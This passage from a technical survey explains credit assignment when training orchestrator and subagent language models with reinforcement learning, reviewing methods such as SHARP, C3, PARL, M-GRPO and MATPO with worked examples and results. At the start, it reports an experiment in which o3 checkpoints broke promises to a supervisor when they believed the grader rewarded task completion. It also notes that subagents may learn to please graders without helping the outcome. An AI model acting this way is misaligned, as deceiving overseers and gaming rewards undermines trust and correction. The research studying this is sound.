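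Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue what they believe a grader rewards. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

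A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore affected behavior more as training progressed, which a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not explain.

This makes it more plausible that a subagent trained on the final outcome could come to pursue that outcome, but o3 was not a subagent in this experiment. A subagent might also pursue whatever makes its own report look good, even if its reward came from the final answer. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could use the same method to teach one copy of a trained subagent that graders score its report, and another that they score the orchestrator's final answer. If the first copy wrote terse reports and the second wrote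 thorough ones, the subagent would be acting on its beliefs about the reward. If both wrote the same report, a learned habit would be the more likely explanation.

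## Dividing one final reward among roles

Under a shared outcome reward, a successful rollout reinforces even an instance that made success less likely. Suppose a subagent sometimes relies on an outdated source, which lowers the chance of a correct final answer from 80% to 70%. Training discourages the mistake on average, but 70% of the rollouts that contain it still succeed and therefore reinforce it.

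### Why the signal weakens in longer rollouts

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, whether the rollout contains five decisions or 500. A simple model shows what this means for each decision. Suppose that a rollout contains K independent decisions, each between two equally likely options, and that decision i changes the chance of success by dᵢ. A pass-or-fail score has a variance of at most 0.25, and decision i alone accounts for dᵢ²/4 of it. Since these contributions cannot add up to more than the total,

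d₁² + d₂² + … + d_K² ≤ 1

The typical effect of a decision (the root mean square) is therefore at most 1/√K.

Detecting a decision's effect requires comparing rollouts that took one option with rollouts that took the other. With n rollouts split evenly and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n. An effect of size d therefore reaches twice its standard error after 4/d² rollouts. For a typical decision this is at least 4K, where K is the number of decisions, so the number of rollouts needed grows at least in proportion to K.

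In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, in which agents averaged about 64 turns. With one decision per turn, a typical decision could change the success rate by at most 12.5 percentage points, and detecting an effect of that size would take at least 256 rollouts. Real decisions affect one another, and some matter more than others. A few may have large effects and be easy to learn, but the rest then account for less of the variance in outcomes. Training can still work because similar decisions recur across many tasks, so evidence about them accumulates.

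### What exact credit would reward

Let Q(m) again be the average final score after a subagent writes report m. The ideal credit for the report is

credit = Q(m) − average Q over the reports the subagent might have written

For the two reports on chip makers' directors, exact credit would assign +0.10 and −0.10 in every rollout, whereas the shared outcome reward produced these values only on average.

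With better credit assignment, training rewards each instance more precisely for its effect on the final outcome. The target is still the final outcome, and the horizon still covers the whole task. More precise credit also reduces noise, which may even help a subagent learn from effects that appear after it has ended.

### Comparing each role with itself

The simplest adjustment changes only the baseline, not the reward. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Dr. MAS* that an orchestrator may call some agents more often than others, or only in certain situations, so a single baseline for all agents can be badly wrong for a particular one.

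Suppose an orchestrator calls a fact-checking subagent in four of eight rollouts, mostly when the search has gone badly. The four rollouts without the checker all succeed, but only one of the four with it does. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The checker's text gets an advantage of +0.77 in the successful rollout and −1.29 in each failed one, an average of −0.77. Training would make most of what the checker wrote less likely, regardless of its quality.

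Feng and colleagues instead use the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at the steps where that agent was active:

advantage for agent k = (R − μₖ) ÷ σₖ

The checker's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43, so its advantages become +1.73 and −0.58, which average zero when weighted by how often each occurs. If an agent acts several times in a rollout, that rollout's reward enters the agent's mean and standard deviation once for each action.

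A wrong baseline mostly adds noise, because a constant offset cancels out over many samples. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] ÷ σ²

where μ and σ describe the whole group. The factor is 1.4 in the example. It would be 7.5 for an agent active in only two of 16 rollouts if one of those two were the group's only failure. Normalising by agent brings it back to 1.

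This method needs no extra rollouts, but it does not divide credit within a rollout. If every agent acts exactly once in every rollout, each agent's mean and standard deviation equal the group's, and all agents get the same advantage as under ordinary GRPO. The method is better described as a way to stabilise training, which fits the results.

On mathematics problems, normalising by agent raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.5 points across four configurations. On search questions, Feng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 15.2%, but about three quarters of the gain in points came from one configuration, in which each role had its own 7-billion-parameter model. In that configuration, the system trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling its search agent altogether and scored 28.0, compared with 43.8 when trained with normalisation by agent. The other three search configurations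 gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points.

### Removing a subagent

A more direct way to measure a subagent's contribution is to remove it and see how the result changes. With several subagents, however, the answer depends on which others are present. Consider an orchestrator with two subagents, A and B, and these invented chances of success:

| Subagents present | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
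| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. If A joins before B, A adds 0.4 and B then adds 0.2. If B joins before A, B adds nothing and A then adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. These sum to 0.6, the total that the two subagents add to the orchestrator's 0.2.

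Leave-one-out credit measures only how much the full team would lose without each member. Removing A lowers success from 0.8 to 0.2, so A gets 0.6. Removing B lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6, so B gets 0.2. These credits total 0.8, which is more than the real gain of 0.6, because B helps only when A is present and both subagents receive full credit for the 0.2 they produce jointly. The total can also be less than the real gain. If either subagent alone were enough to reach 0.8, removing one would change nothing and both would get zero, while the Shapley value would give each 0.3.

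The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because it requires the success rate for every possible subset of subagents. With ten subagents, there are 1,024 subsets, while leave-one-out credit needs only ten reruns, one without each subagent.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called SHARP, whose name refers to Shapley values but whose formula is leave-one-out:

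credit for subagent m = R(full rollout) − R(rollout with m masked)

SHARP keeps the rest of the rollout in place. It gives the orchestrator a share of its subagents' average credit, counting negative credits as zero. Each instance's total reward is a weighted sum of the shared outcome reward, its credit and a score for making valid tool calls. Only the tool-call score is independent of the final answer. SHARP then normalises the totals separately for each agent.

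Because R is either 0 or 1, a single comparison can miss a harmful subagent. Masking a subagent in a successful rollout cannot raise the score, so no subagent in that rollout can receive negative credit. If the orchestrator succeeds despite a harmful report, the subagent that wrote it gets zero credit and still receives the shared reward. A harmful subagent gets negative credit only when the rollout failed and would have succeeded without that subagent.

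After training with SHARP, removing a subagent did not change whether the final answer was correct in about 83% of cases. Of all subagents, 12.96% had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, compared with 11.03% and 5.48% in a baseline. Some of the subagents that made no difference may have been useless, and others may have duplicated work that was needed.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, which gives the planner and workers the same outcome reward. SHARP's advantage was 3.8 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several linked facts, but only 0.2 on FRAMES. On MuSiQue, Li and colleagues also tested the credit for each role separately. Credit for the planner alone raised accuracy from 47.0 to 47.6, credit for the workers alone raised it to 48.0, and both together raised it to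 50.8.

The overshoot in leave-one-out credit matters less than it may seem from the example. When training compares two reports that A might write, leave-one-out credit subtracts the team's success without A from each result. If B never sees A's report, the amount subtracted does not depend on what A wrote, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The exact Shapley value gives half its weight to how well A does without B, so it would partly reward A for being useful in a team that never runs, for example by duplicating B's work. Shapley values are better suited to comparing subagents than to choosing between one subagent's reports.

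### Replacing one message

Removing a subagent's report puts the orchestrator in a situation it would rarely meet in practice, because subagents normally return something. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this shifts all the credit at that point by the same amount, and that running more rollouts does not remove the shift. The shift does not change the ranking of a subagent's possible reports, but it can make comparisons between agents wrong.

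The C3 method replaces a message in a recorded run with others that the same agent might have written. It samples several alternatives from the point just before the message, then continues the task to the end several times from each one. The credit for an alternative is its average final score minus the average final score of the others.

Suppose that the chip-maker subagent writes four different reports and the orchestrator finishes the task four times from each. If the success rates are 75%, 50%, 50% and 25%, the credits are +0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33. All four reports follow exactly the same history, so earlier luck cannot explain the differences, though later luck still can. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance of a credit is

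σ² × n ÷ [c × (n − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of the final score after a given message. At a success rate near 50%, σ² is about 0.25. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the standard deviation of a credit is then about 0.29, nearly as large as the biggest credit in the example.

The formula does not include the number of agents, so a longer workflow does not by itself make the credit noisier, though it can make the credit smaller. For the opening message of each workflow, Chen, Sun and colleagues used four alternatives and four continuations. They split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

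| Workflow | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.64 |
| Four-turn workflow | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.01 |

The workflow with a planner and parallel solvers most resembles an orchestrator with subagents. In the ten-agent chain, replacing the opening message made almost no difference to the final score. The true values of the alternative messages had a variance of 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain. By the same formula, matching the two-agent chain's agreement would take roughly 60 times as many continuations. Replaying removes the noise from earlier decisions, but it does not enlarge the small differences between messages that barely affect the outcome.

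Replaying worked well on the two-agent chain, where the signal was strong. Credit from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 continuations, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic, a model trained to predict the value of each message, reached only 0.29 after training on the same rollouts.

Chen, Sun and colleagues then used C3 to train two 4-billion-parameter agents, one to write a plan and the other to solve the problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the pair scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when both agents were trained on one shared score and 69.3% when they were trained with a critic. These are averages over five training runs with answers limited to 512 tokens. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and only one training run per method, C3 raised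 the average score across four benchmarks by 2.3 points over the untrained model, while the critic-based method raised it by 1.2.

C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method in that longer setting. Both methods could produce eight final answers per problem, but C3 wrote two plans and continued each four times, which took ten messages instead of 16. The saving depends on having few decisions to credit. In a system with ten subagents, crediting every report using four alternatives and four continuations of each would take 160 partial runs per task.

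The method also requires saving and restoring everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and memory, or redrawing it from the same probability distribution. A subagent that changes a live database or website may leave a state that cannot be restored from text alone. Zhang gives an extreme example of what logs can omit, in which an agent's action always matches a hidden condition and the agent always succeeds. The same logs are consistent with the action raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points and with the action lowering it by 50.

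### Crediting the orchestrator's decisions

An orchestrator's plan contains several decisions that a single score also lumps together. In *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator writes a structured plan that gives each worker a duty, a model size and a list of the earlier outputs it may read. After running the plan, training changes one of these fields and runs the plan again. The change replaces a specific duty with a generic one, picks the next smaller model or deletes one link between workers. The credit is

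ΔR = R(original plan) − R(edited plan)

An additional term in the training objective then makes the better value of that field more likely. This term applies only to the tokens in the field and grows stronger with the size of ΔR, up to a cap. The rest is ordinary GRPO on the whole plan. The reward combines task success with a bonus for using fewer tokens and a penalty for complicated plans, so a field can earn credit for reducing token use.

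Each rollout gets at most one edit, and workers it doesn't affect do not have to run again. The extra runs increased training tokens by 21.6%. Chen, Liu and colleagues report a comparison with GRPO alone on three benchmarks. Accuracy was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher, and the trained system used 10% to 32% fewer worker tokens. The reduction in tokens may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy.

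Doubling the weight of the field-level term lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, leaving it below that of GRPO without the term. One possible reason is that each comparison relies on a single edited run, so chance can look like a real effect. The edits also go in only one direction, so they can show that a large model was unnecessary but not that a larger one would have helped.

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to larger units. Its orchestrator repeatedly sets an intermediate objective, called a milestone, and plans the subtasks needed to reach it. Frozen executors carry out the subtasks. Training first samples several complete runs, then returns to randomly chosen milestones and plans. At each one, it keeps the earlier history, samples a different decision and reruns the rest of the task.

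The credit for a milestone or plan depends on how many of the runs that pass through it succeed. Liu and colleagues calculate the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a hypothetical alternative that was tried in the same number of runs and failed every time. They use this probability instead of the plain success rate because one success in one run is weaker evidence than four in four. One success in one run scores 0.83, and four in four score 0.996. Two in four score 0.92, more than one in one, so the measure partly rewards a milestone or plan for having been tested more often.

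Ablations nevertheless support using this measure. Replacing it with the plain success rate lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points across three groups of benchmarks. Replacing the branching runs with independent ones lowered performance by 3.5 to 4.2 points. The full method beat the strongest competing system on each of seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

Branching isolates the effect of a decision less strictly than C3 does. Liu and colleagues compare costs only between decisions that share a history, but they normalise success scores over all milestones or all plans for the same question. A mediocre plan that follows an excellent start can therefore score higher than a good plan that follows a poor start.

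### Credit for single tokens

Within a long report, one sentence may be useful and the next misleading. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* uses later messages to distinguish between them. In self-distillation, a model first writes some text and then assesses it again with information it did not have while writing. In its basic form, the signal for each token is

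log π(token | context and later information) − log π(token | context)

Suppose the chip-maker subagent names someone as a current director, and a later message mentions that this person has resigned. Given that message, the model would assign a lower probability to the director's name, so those tokens would get a negative signal. The rest of the report could still get a positive one.

This requires another pass over existing text but no new continuation of the task, so it takes far less compute than replaying. But it relies on the model's own judgement of what it should have written, and a later message that is wrong but persuasive could train the subagent to make the same mistake. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang treats probability ratios, critics and automated judges as proxies for credit unless researchers have checked them against actual continuations.

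### How much work exists at each level

Zhang's survey of orchestration traces also sorted its hand-picked pool of 84 works by the smallest unit that receives a training signal. As of May 2026, 23 assigned signals to agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the orchestrator, 5 to turns and 2 to individual messages. The other 36 had no applicable unit, partly because the pool includes benchmarks and older work on multi-agent learning. C3 was the only work in the pool that explicitly estimated how a different message would have changed the outcome.

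The reported gains are hard to rank because the experiments use different models, tasks and baselines. C3's clearest gains come from two-agent mathematics teams without tools, while SHARP's come from web research with a planner and several workers. Testing both methods on the same research system would show whether replaying individual reports is worth the extra compute when subagents run long searches and many reports don't affect the answer.

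## Training only the orchestrator or training every role

A developer can avoid dividing credit among subagents by freezing them and training only the orchestrator. Training the subagents too can make them better at their work, but the developer then has to divide credit among them, and each role has to learn while the others keep changing.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, copies of the model saved earlier in training, and PARL treats their reports as observations.

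In the technical report on *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot says it froze the subagents because a shared final score makes it unclear which agent deserves credit, and because training both roles together is unstable. Moonshot also made training more efficient by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

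The last term, r_perf, scores the outcome of the whole task. r_parallel rewards creating subagents, so that the orchestrator doesn't learn to do everything itself. r_finish rewards the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks, which discourages the orchestrator from creating them just to earn r_parallel. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the task outcome is rewarded.

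A hypothetical example shows why the bonuses help early in training and why they must later be removed. Suppose that four rollouts of a hard task all fail. Two used subagents that finished their subtasks, and two used no subagents. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, and each bonus term is 1 for the rollouts with subagents and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Moonshot's update subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The orchestrator therefore learns to try delegation even though every rollout failed, whereas the outcome reward alone would have given all four an advantage of zero.

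Suppose that all four rollouts succeed because the task is easy enough for one agent. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are the same as before. Training would push the orchestrator to delegate even though delegating has no benefit. Once both weights reach zero, neither group produces an update.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that favour delegation, such as searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

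### Counting only the longest branch

PARL limits an attempt by its critical steps instead of its total steps. The measure divides a rollout into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, either by using a tool itself or by starting a group of subagents that run at the same time. The next stage cannot begin until the slowest subagent has finished, so

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

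Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of work more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18, the stage takes 1 + 18 = 19. Running those three subagents one after another would take three stages and 18 + 18 + 19 = 55 critical steps.

With a limit of 25 critical steps, only the even parallel split would finish. The orchestrator therefore still has an incentive to balance the work after the bonuses disappear, because an unbalanced split can run out of steps and fail.

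The measure reflects waiting time and does not include total computation. In the balanced example, the orchestrator could add a fourth subagent that repeats 15 steps of another's work, and the measure would still be 19. Wu and colleagues, who use nearly the same measure to evaluate their system, also report total tokens because redundant subagents can make a system look more parallel without doing useful work.

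### What the Kimi K2.5 results compare

Moonshot tested the same model as a swarm and as a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The WideSearch benchmark consists of tasks that require collecting many facts. Item-level F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found. The swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent at reaching a given F1, and its advantage grew with the target. As Moonshot raised the target from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value.

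These figures compare a swarm with a single agent, not frozen subagents with co-trained ones, so they are not evidence that freezing was the better choice. They also do not separate the effect of PARL from other differences between the two set-ups. According to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm can use up to 100 subagents (300 in the later K2.6, according to Zhang). On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps and each subagent had up to 100, so the swarm could do far more work in total. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history as its context filled up, its BrowseComp score rose from 60.6% to 74.9%, which closes most of the gap with the swarm.

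Wu and colleagues' tests suggest that delegation can help a strong model even without further training. They ran several models on BrowseComp with and without subagents, using their own software to manage the delegation. Subagents raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 67.4% to 75.3% and that of Qwen3.8-Max from 63.2% to 72.3%, though the team had trained neither model. The smaller Ling-3-Flash gained nothing at first, scoring 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents. Kimi K2.5's improvement may likewise come partly from having subagents and partly from learning to use them.

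### Two other systems that train only the coordinator

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) presents Puppeteer, a system whose coordinator has a simpler job than Moonshot's orchestrator. It repeatedly chooses which agent from a fixed pool should act next, and does not create subagents or write their instructions. Its reward is the quality of the final result minus a penalty for computation. With a pool of larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, training raised the average score across four benchmarks from 0.69 to 0.77. Token use mostly fell. The coordinator learned to stop earlier with the larger models, while with smaller ones it kept using about as many agents but chose ones that used fewer tokens.

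The results with smaller models also show how much the agents' own abilities matter. A mixed pool of these models barely improved, from 0.627 to 0.632, while a pool in which every agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.507 to 0.615. Both pools ended at about the same level, far below the pool of larger models, as would be expected if the agents' fixed skills limited the benefit of better coordination.

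AgentFlow has four modules, a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, trained only the planner and gave each of its turns the same reward for a correct final answer. All four modules started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the average scores on six benchmarks with different planners:

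| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with reinforcement learning | 55.7 |

A small planner trained with the other modules frozen did better than a much larger planner without that training. It improved partly by learning which tools suited which questions. On medical exam questions, for instance, general Google searches fell from 66.2% to 10.9% of its tool calls, while Wikipedia searches rose from zero to 59.8%. Training the planner can evidently get much more out of frozen modules. The experiment doesn't show how much further the system would have improved if the other three modules had been trained too.

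### Co-training with M-GRPO

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained both roles with M-GRPO. The orchestrator (their "main agent") and the subagent are separate models that both start from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The orchestrator plans and can call a reasoning tool, while the subagent searches and reads web pages. The two models train on separate groups of servers, and no gradients pass between the models. The orchestrator's servers write its rewards to a shared database, and the subagent's servers read them to compute the subagent's rewards.

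Each role has its own reward:

orchestrator's reward = 0.1 × valid format + 0.9 × correct final answer

subagent's reward = 0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct final answer + 0.5 × subtask score

The subtask score is a language model's grade of how well the subagent carried out its assignment. Output in an invalid format earns zero in either role. Hong and colleagues describe the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 as crucial. Too much weight on the final answer often penalises a subagent that did good work for the orchestrator's mistakes, while too much on the subtask score teaches the subagent to please the grader in ways that do not help the final answer.

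The two reports on chip makers' directors show how this compromise works. With a valid format, the terse report earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 on average, and the thorough one earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.78. The thorough report helps the final answer more, so it earns the higher reward even though the subtask score has the larger weight. The subagent is therefore still trained to take the outcome of the whole task into account.

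But this preference is much weaker than under a pure shared reward, because the subtask score is higher for the other report. If the grader always gives the same report the same score, the gap of 0.03 reaches twice its standard error only after about 327 rollouts with each report, compared with 46 under the shared reward. If the grader gave the thorough report 0.95, both the subtask score and the shared reward would favor it, and about 27 rollouts would be enough. Mixing in a subtask score speeds up learning when the grader agrees with the final outcome and slows it down otherwise.

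### When the number of subagent calls varies

An orchestrator may call its subagent twice in one rollout and seven times in the next, but the training software works best with batches of a fixed size. Hong and colleagues set a target of eight subagent runs per rollout, enough to cover about 99% of rollouts. They randomly duplicate runs when a rollout has fewer than eight and randomly drop runs when it has more. With eight rollouts per question, the subagent always trains on 64 runs for each question, and the mean and standard deviation of their rewards provide the baseline.

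Duplicating subagent runs gives every rollout equal weight, so an orchestrator that delegates more does not have more influence on the subagent's training. In a rollout with two subagent calls, each run appears four times on average, while in a rollout with eight calls, each appears once. The copies contain no new information, though, so 64 runs may represent far fewer independent attempts.

The common baseline is also weak because it compares subagents that worked on different parts of the question. If one had to find a company's address and another had to work out what happened in a disputed resignation, the second may score below the mean because its subtask was harder. Training would then discourage some of its good work. Comparing several attempts at the same subtask would avoid this, but would require extra runs.

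### Frozen and co-trained subagents compared

Hong and colleagues compared co-training with freezing the subagent. They first trained both models on simple questions to produce correctly formatted output. Starting from those trained models, they then used harder questions and either updated both models or froze the subagent. They tested checkpoints every 25 steps on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, averaging three test runs. Co-training scored higher than freezing the subagent on all three benchmarks throughout this stage. A single agent, trained separately, earned the lowest training rewards of the three set-ups.

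They present these results as curves without a table of scores, and the averaging accounts for variation in the models' answers but not between training runs. Their examples of improved behaviour also mainly concern the orchestrator. In one, it learned to send a logic puzzle to the reasoning tool instead of the web searcher, and in another, it included a condition in its instructions that it had previously left out, but it could have learned both if it had been the only role trained.

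Wu and colleagues provide figures for a similar comparison, in which one model plays both roles. Their run with a plain shared reward, after which fewer of the subagents' reports were helpful, was one of three kinds of reinforcement learning that they tried on the same data and from the same starting model. Another trained only the orchestrator. The third, called LEAD-RL, updates both roles but uses the judge's labels to filter the subagents' advantages. A helpful report never receives a negative advantage, and a harmful one never receives a positive advantage. These are the results on BrowseComp:

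| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both roles, filtered credit | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

With a plain shared reward, co-training was only 0.6 points more accurate than freezing the subagents, a difference that could be due to chance. With filtered credit, it was 3.1 points more accurate than freezing and used 42% fewer critical steps. The filtered-credit run was trained on the judge's labels, so its higher share of helpful reports partly reflects what it was optimised for. Accuracy and critical steps are better evidence, and they suggest that the value of co-training depends heavily on how well the method assigns credit. This supports Moonshot's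 concern about ambiguous credit, but it also shows that filtering credit can address the problem without freezing the subagents.

*JoMoHa* (2026) reports a larger gain from training two models together, in a somewhat different system. One model, the Engineer, writes the program that surrounds a second model, the Solver, and guides its work. Training both models gave a success rate of 97.0%. Training the Solver with the Engineer frozen gave 90.5% at the same point, and 91.5% at best. Improving only the surrounding program, which is closest to training only an orchestrator, gave 80.5%. In web research, *WideSeek-R1* (2026) also found that its system did best when the trained model filled both roles.

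### A ceiling and a moving target

The main drawback of freezing the subagents is that they cannot acquire new skills. Suppose a task has five subtasks, all of which must succeed, and a frozen subagent gets each one right with probability 0.9. Even an orchestrator that divides the task perfectly will succeed only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If co-training raised the subagent's accuracy to 0.95, it would succeed 77% of the time.

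The orchestrator can partly compensate for the subagents' errors. It could assign every subtask to two subagents, and if their errors were independent and it always recognised the correct report, each subtask would succeed 99% of the time and the whole task 95% of the time. This would double the subagents' work, and it would not help when the subagents shared a weakness, for instance if none of them could read a scanned company filing. Better instructions and repeated attempts can only draw out skills that the frozen model already has.

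Freezing the subagents also solves only part of the credit problem, because the orchestrator still gets one score for all its decisions. In the example above, a perfect plan fails 41% of the time because of the subagents' mistakes, and training on each failure discourages that plan.

In return, the orchestrator trains in a stable environment, whereas under co-training the best choice for one role can change as the other role learns. For example, two programs in *JoMoHa* tied at 95.0% when paired with an earlier version of the Solver, but scored 95.0% and 96.5% with a later one. Similarly, an orchestrator might learn to check every report from a weak subagent and later have to unlearn this as the subagent improves.

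A changing partner does not necessarily prevent progress. Suppose that both roles train on the same final score, and let g₁ and g₂ be the directions in which the orchestrator's and the subagent's weights should move to raise it fastest. If both take a small step of size η in these directions, then

change in final score ≈ η × (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

Neither term can be negative, so the score rises even though each role is changing the other's environment. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the steps are large or when noisy rewards give the wrong directions, and both are common in practice. If the subagent trains on a different reward and moves in direction h, the second term becomes g₂ · h, which is negative when the two rewards conflict. The subagent can then improve on its own reward while making the system worse.

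Wu and colleagues point out that freezing the subagents can also create a mismatch after training. If a developer deploys the updated model in both roles, the orchestrator works with different subagents from the ones it was trained with. Moonshot says the subagents in its tests are based on K2.5.

If the deployed subagents run on the orchestrator's updated weights, training on the whole task has shaped them too, even though the subagents were frozen during training. Habits that the model learned as an orchestrator may then appear in its work as a subagent. A developer willing to run two sets of weights could avoid this by keeping the original frozen checkpoint for the subagents.

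## One set of weights for both roles or separate weights

Keeping an old checkpoint for the subagents means storing and serving two models. A developer can instead use one network for both roles, with a separate context and role prompt for each instance, as *Who Deserves the Reward?* does for SHARP's planner and workers. During training, text from both roles contributes to a single update:

change in weights = η × (g_orch + g_sub)

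Here η is the step size, g_orch is the gradient from the orchestrator's text, and g_sub is the gradient from the subagents' text. Both gradients update the same parameters, so what the model learns in one role can change what it does in the other.

### MATPO step by step

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, train one model to play both roles in web research. Their method, MATPO, works as follows:

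1. The orchestrator reads the question under its role prompt and writes a subtask. Its only tool is a call to a subagent.
2. The call starts a nested rollout, in which the same model reads the subagent prompt and the subtask, searches the web and writes a summary.
3. The summary goes back to the orchestrator, which assigns another subtask or gives a final answer.
4. A language model grades the final answer, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage for each orchestrator rollout.
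5. The training software copies that advantage to every subagent rollout that the orchestrator started.
6. It combines all the rollouts in one batch, masks the prompts and tool responses, and updates the model.

Copying the advantage follows from the policy gradient, in which the final reward multiplies the gradient of everything the model wrote during the attempt.

The reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus up to 0.1 for valid tool calls. The tool-call term averages the success rates of the orchestrator's and the subagents' calls, so both roles share it too.

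Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on multi-step questions and compared MATPO with a single agent trained by GRPO:

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.14% | 33.00% |
| FRAMES | 56.22% | 63.64% |

MATPO's average relative improvement over the single agent is 18.38%. More than half of it comes from GAIA-text, which has only 103 questions, so the gain there is about 11 questions. The single agent got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES after step 120, while MATPO kept improving.

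These results support training with subagents, but they are not evidence for sharing weights, because Mo and colleagues did not train a version with separate models. They chose one model partly to simplify the infrastructure and partly to find out whether a model benefits from experience in several roles, but their comparison did not answer that question.

Accuracy also improved substantially when the subagent's prompt repeated the user's original question.

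### Parallel subagents in WideSeek-R1

*WideSeek-R1* trains one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to act as both the orchestrator and its subagents, with up to ten subagents running in parallel per turn. The tasks require filling in tables with facts from many sources. The reward is mainly the item-level F1 of the finished table, with small adjustments for format, tool use and length. Every instance receives the same advantage.

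The method averages the loss over each instance's tokens, then over the instances in a rollout, and then over rollouts. An orchestrator with N subagents therefore gets 1/(N + 1) of its rollout's weight. In the earlier hypothetical team with ten subagents, this would give the orchestrator 9% of the weight instead of 2%. Without the average over instances, rollouts with many subagents would dominate the update, which would encourage the orchestrator to create more subagents without improving the answer.

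When the final answer has a valid format, one filter treats instances differently by excluding from training any that exceeded their context or turn limit. A subagent that exceeded either limit therefore gets no credit for the team's success.

On the WideSearch benchmark, the trained system reached an item-level F1 of 40.0%, compared with 31.2% for the same system without training and 28.1% for a single agent trained on the same data. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, scored 41.3% as a single agent. Its lead over the trained system was larger on complete rows, with a row-level F1 of 20.7% compared with 15.3%. Both systems got only 0.4% of tables entirely right.

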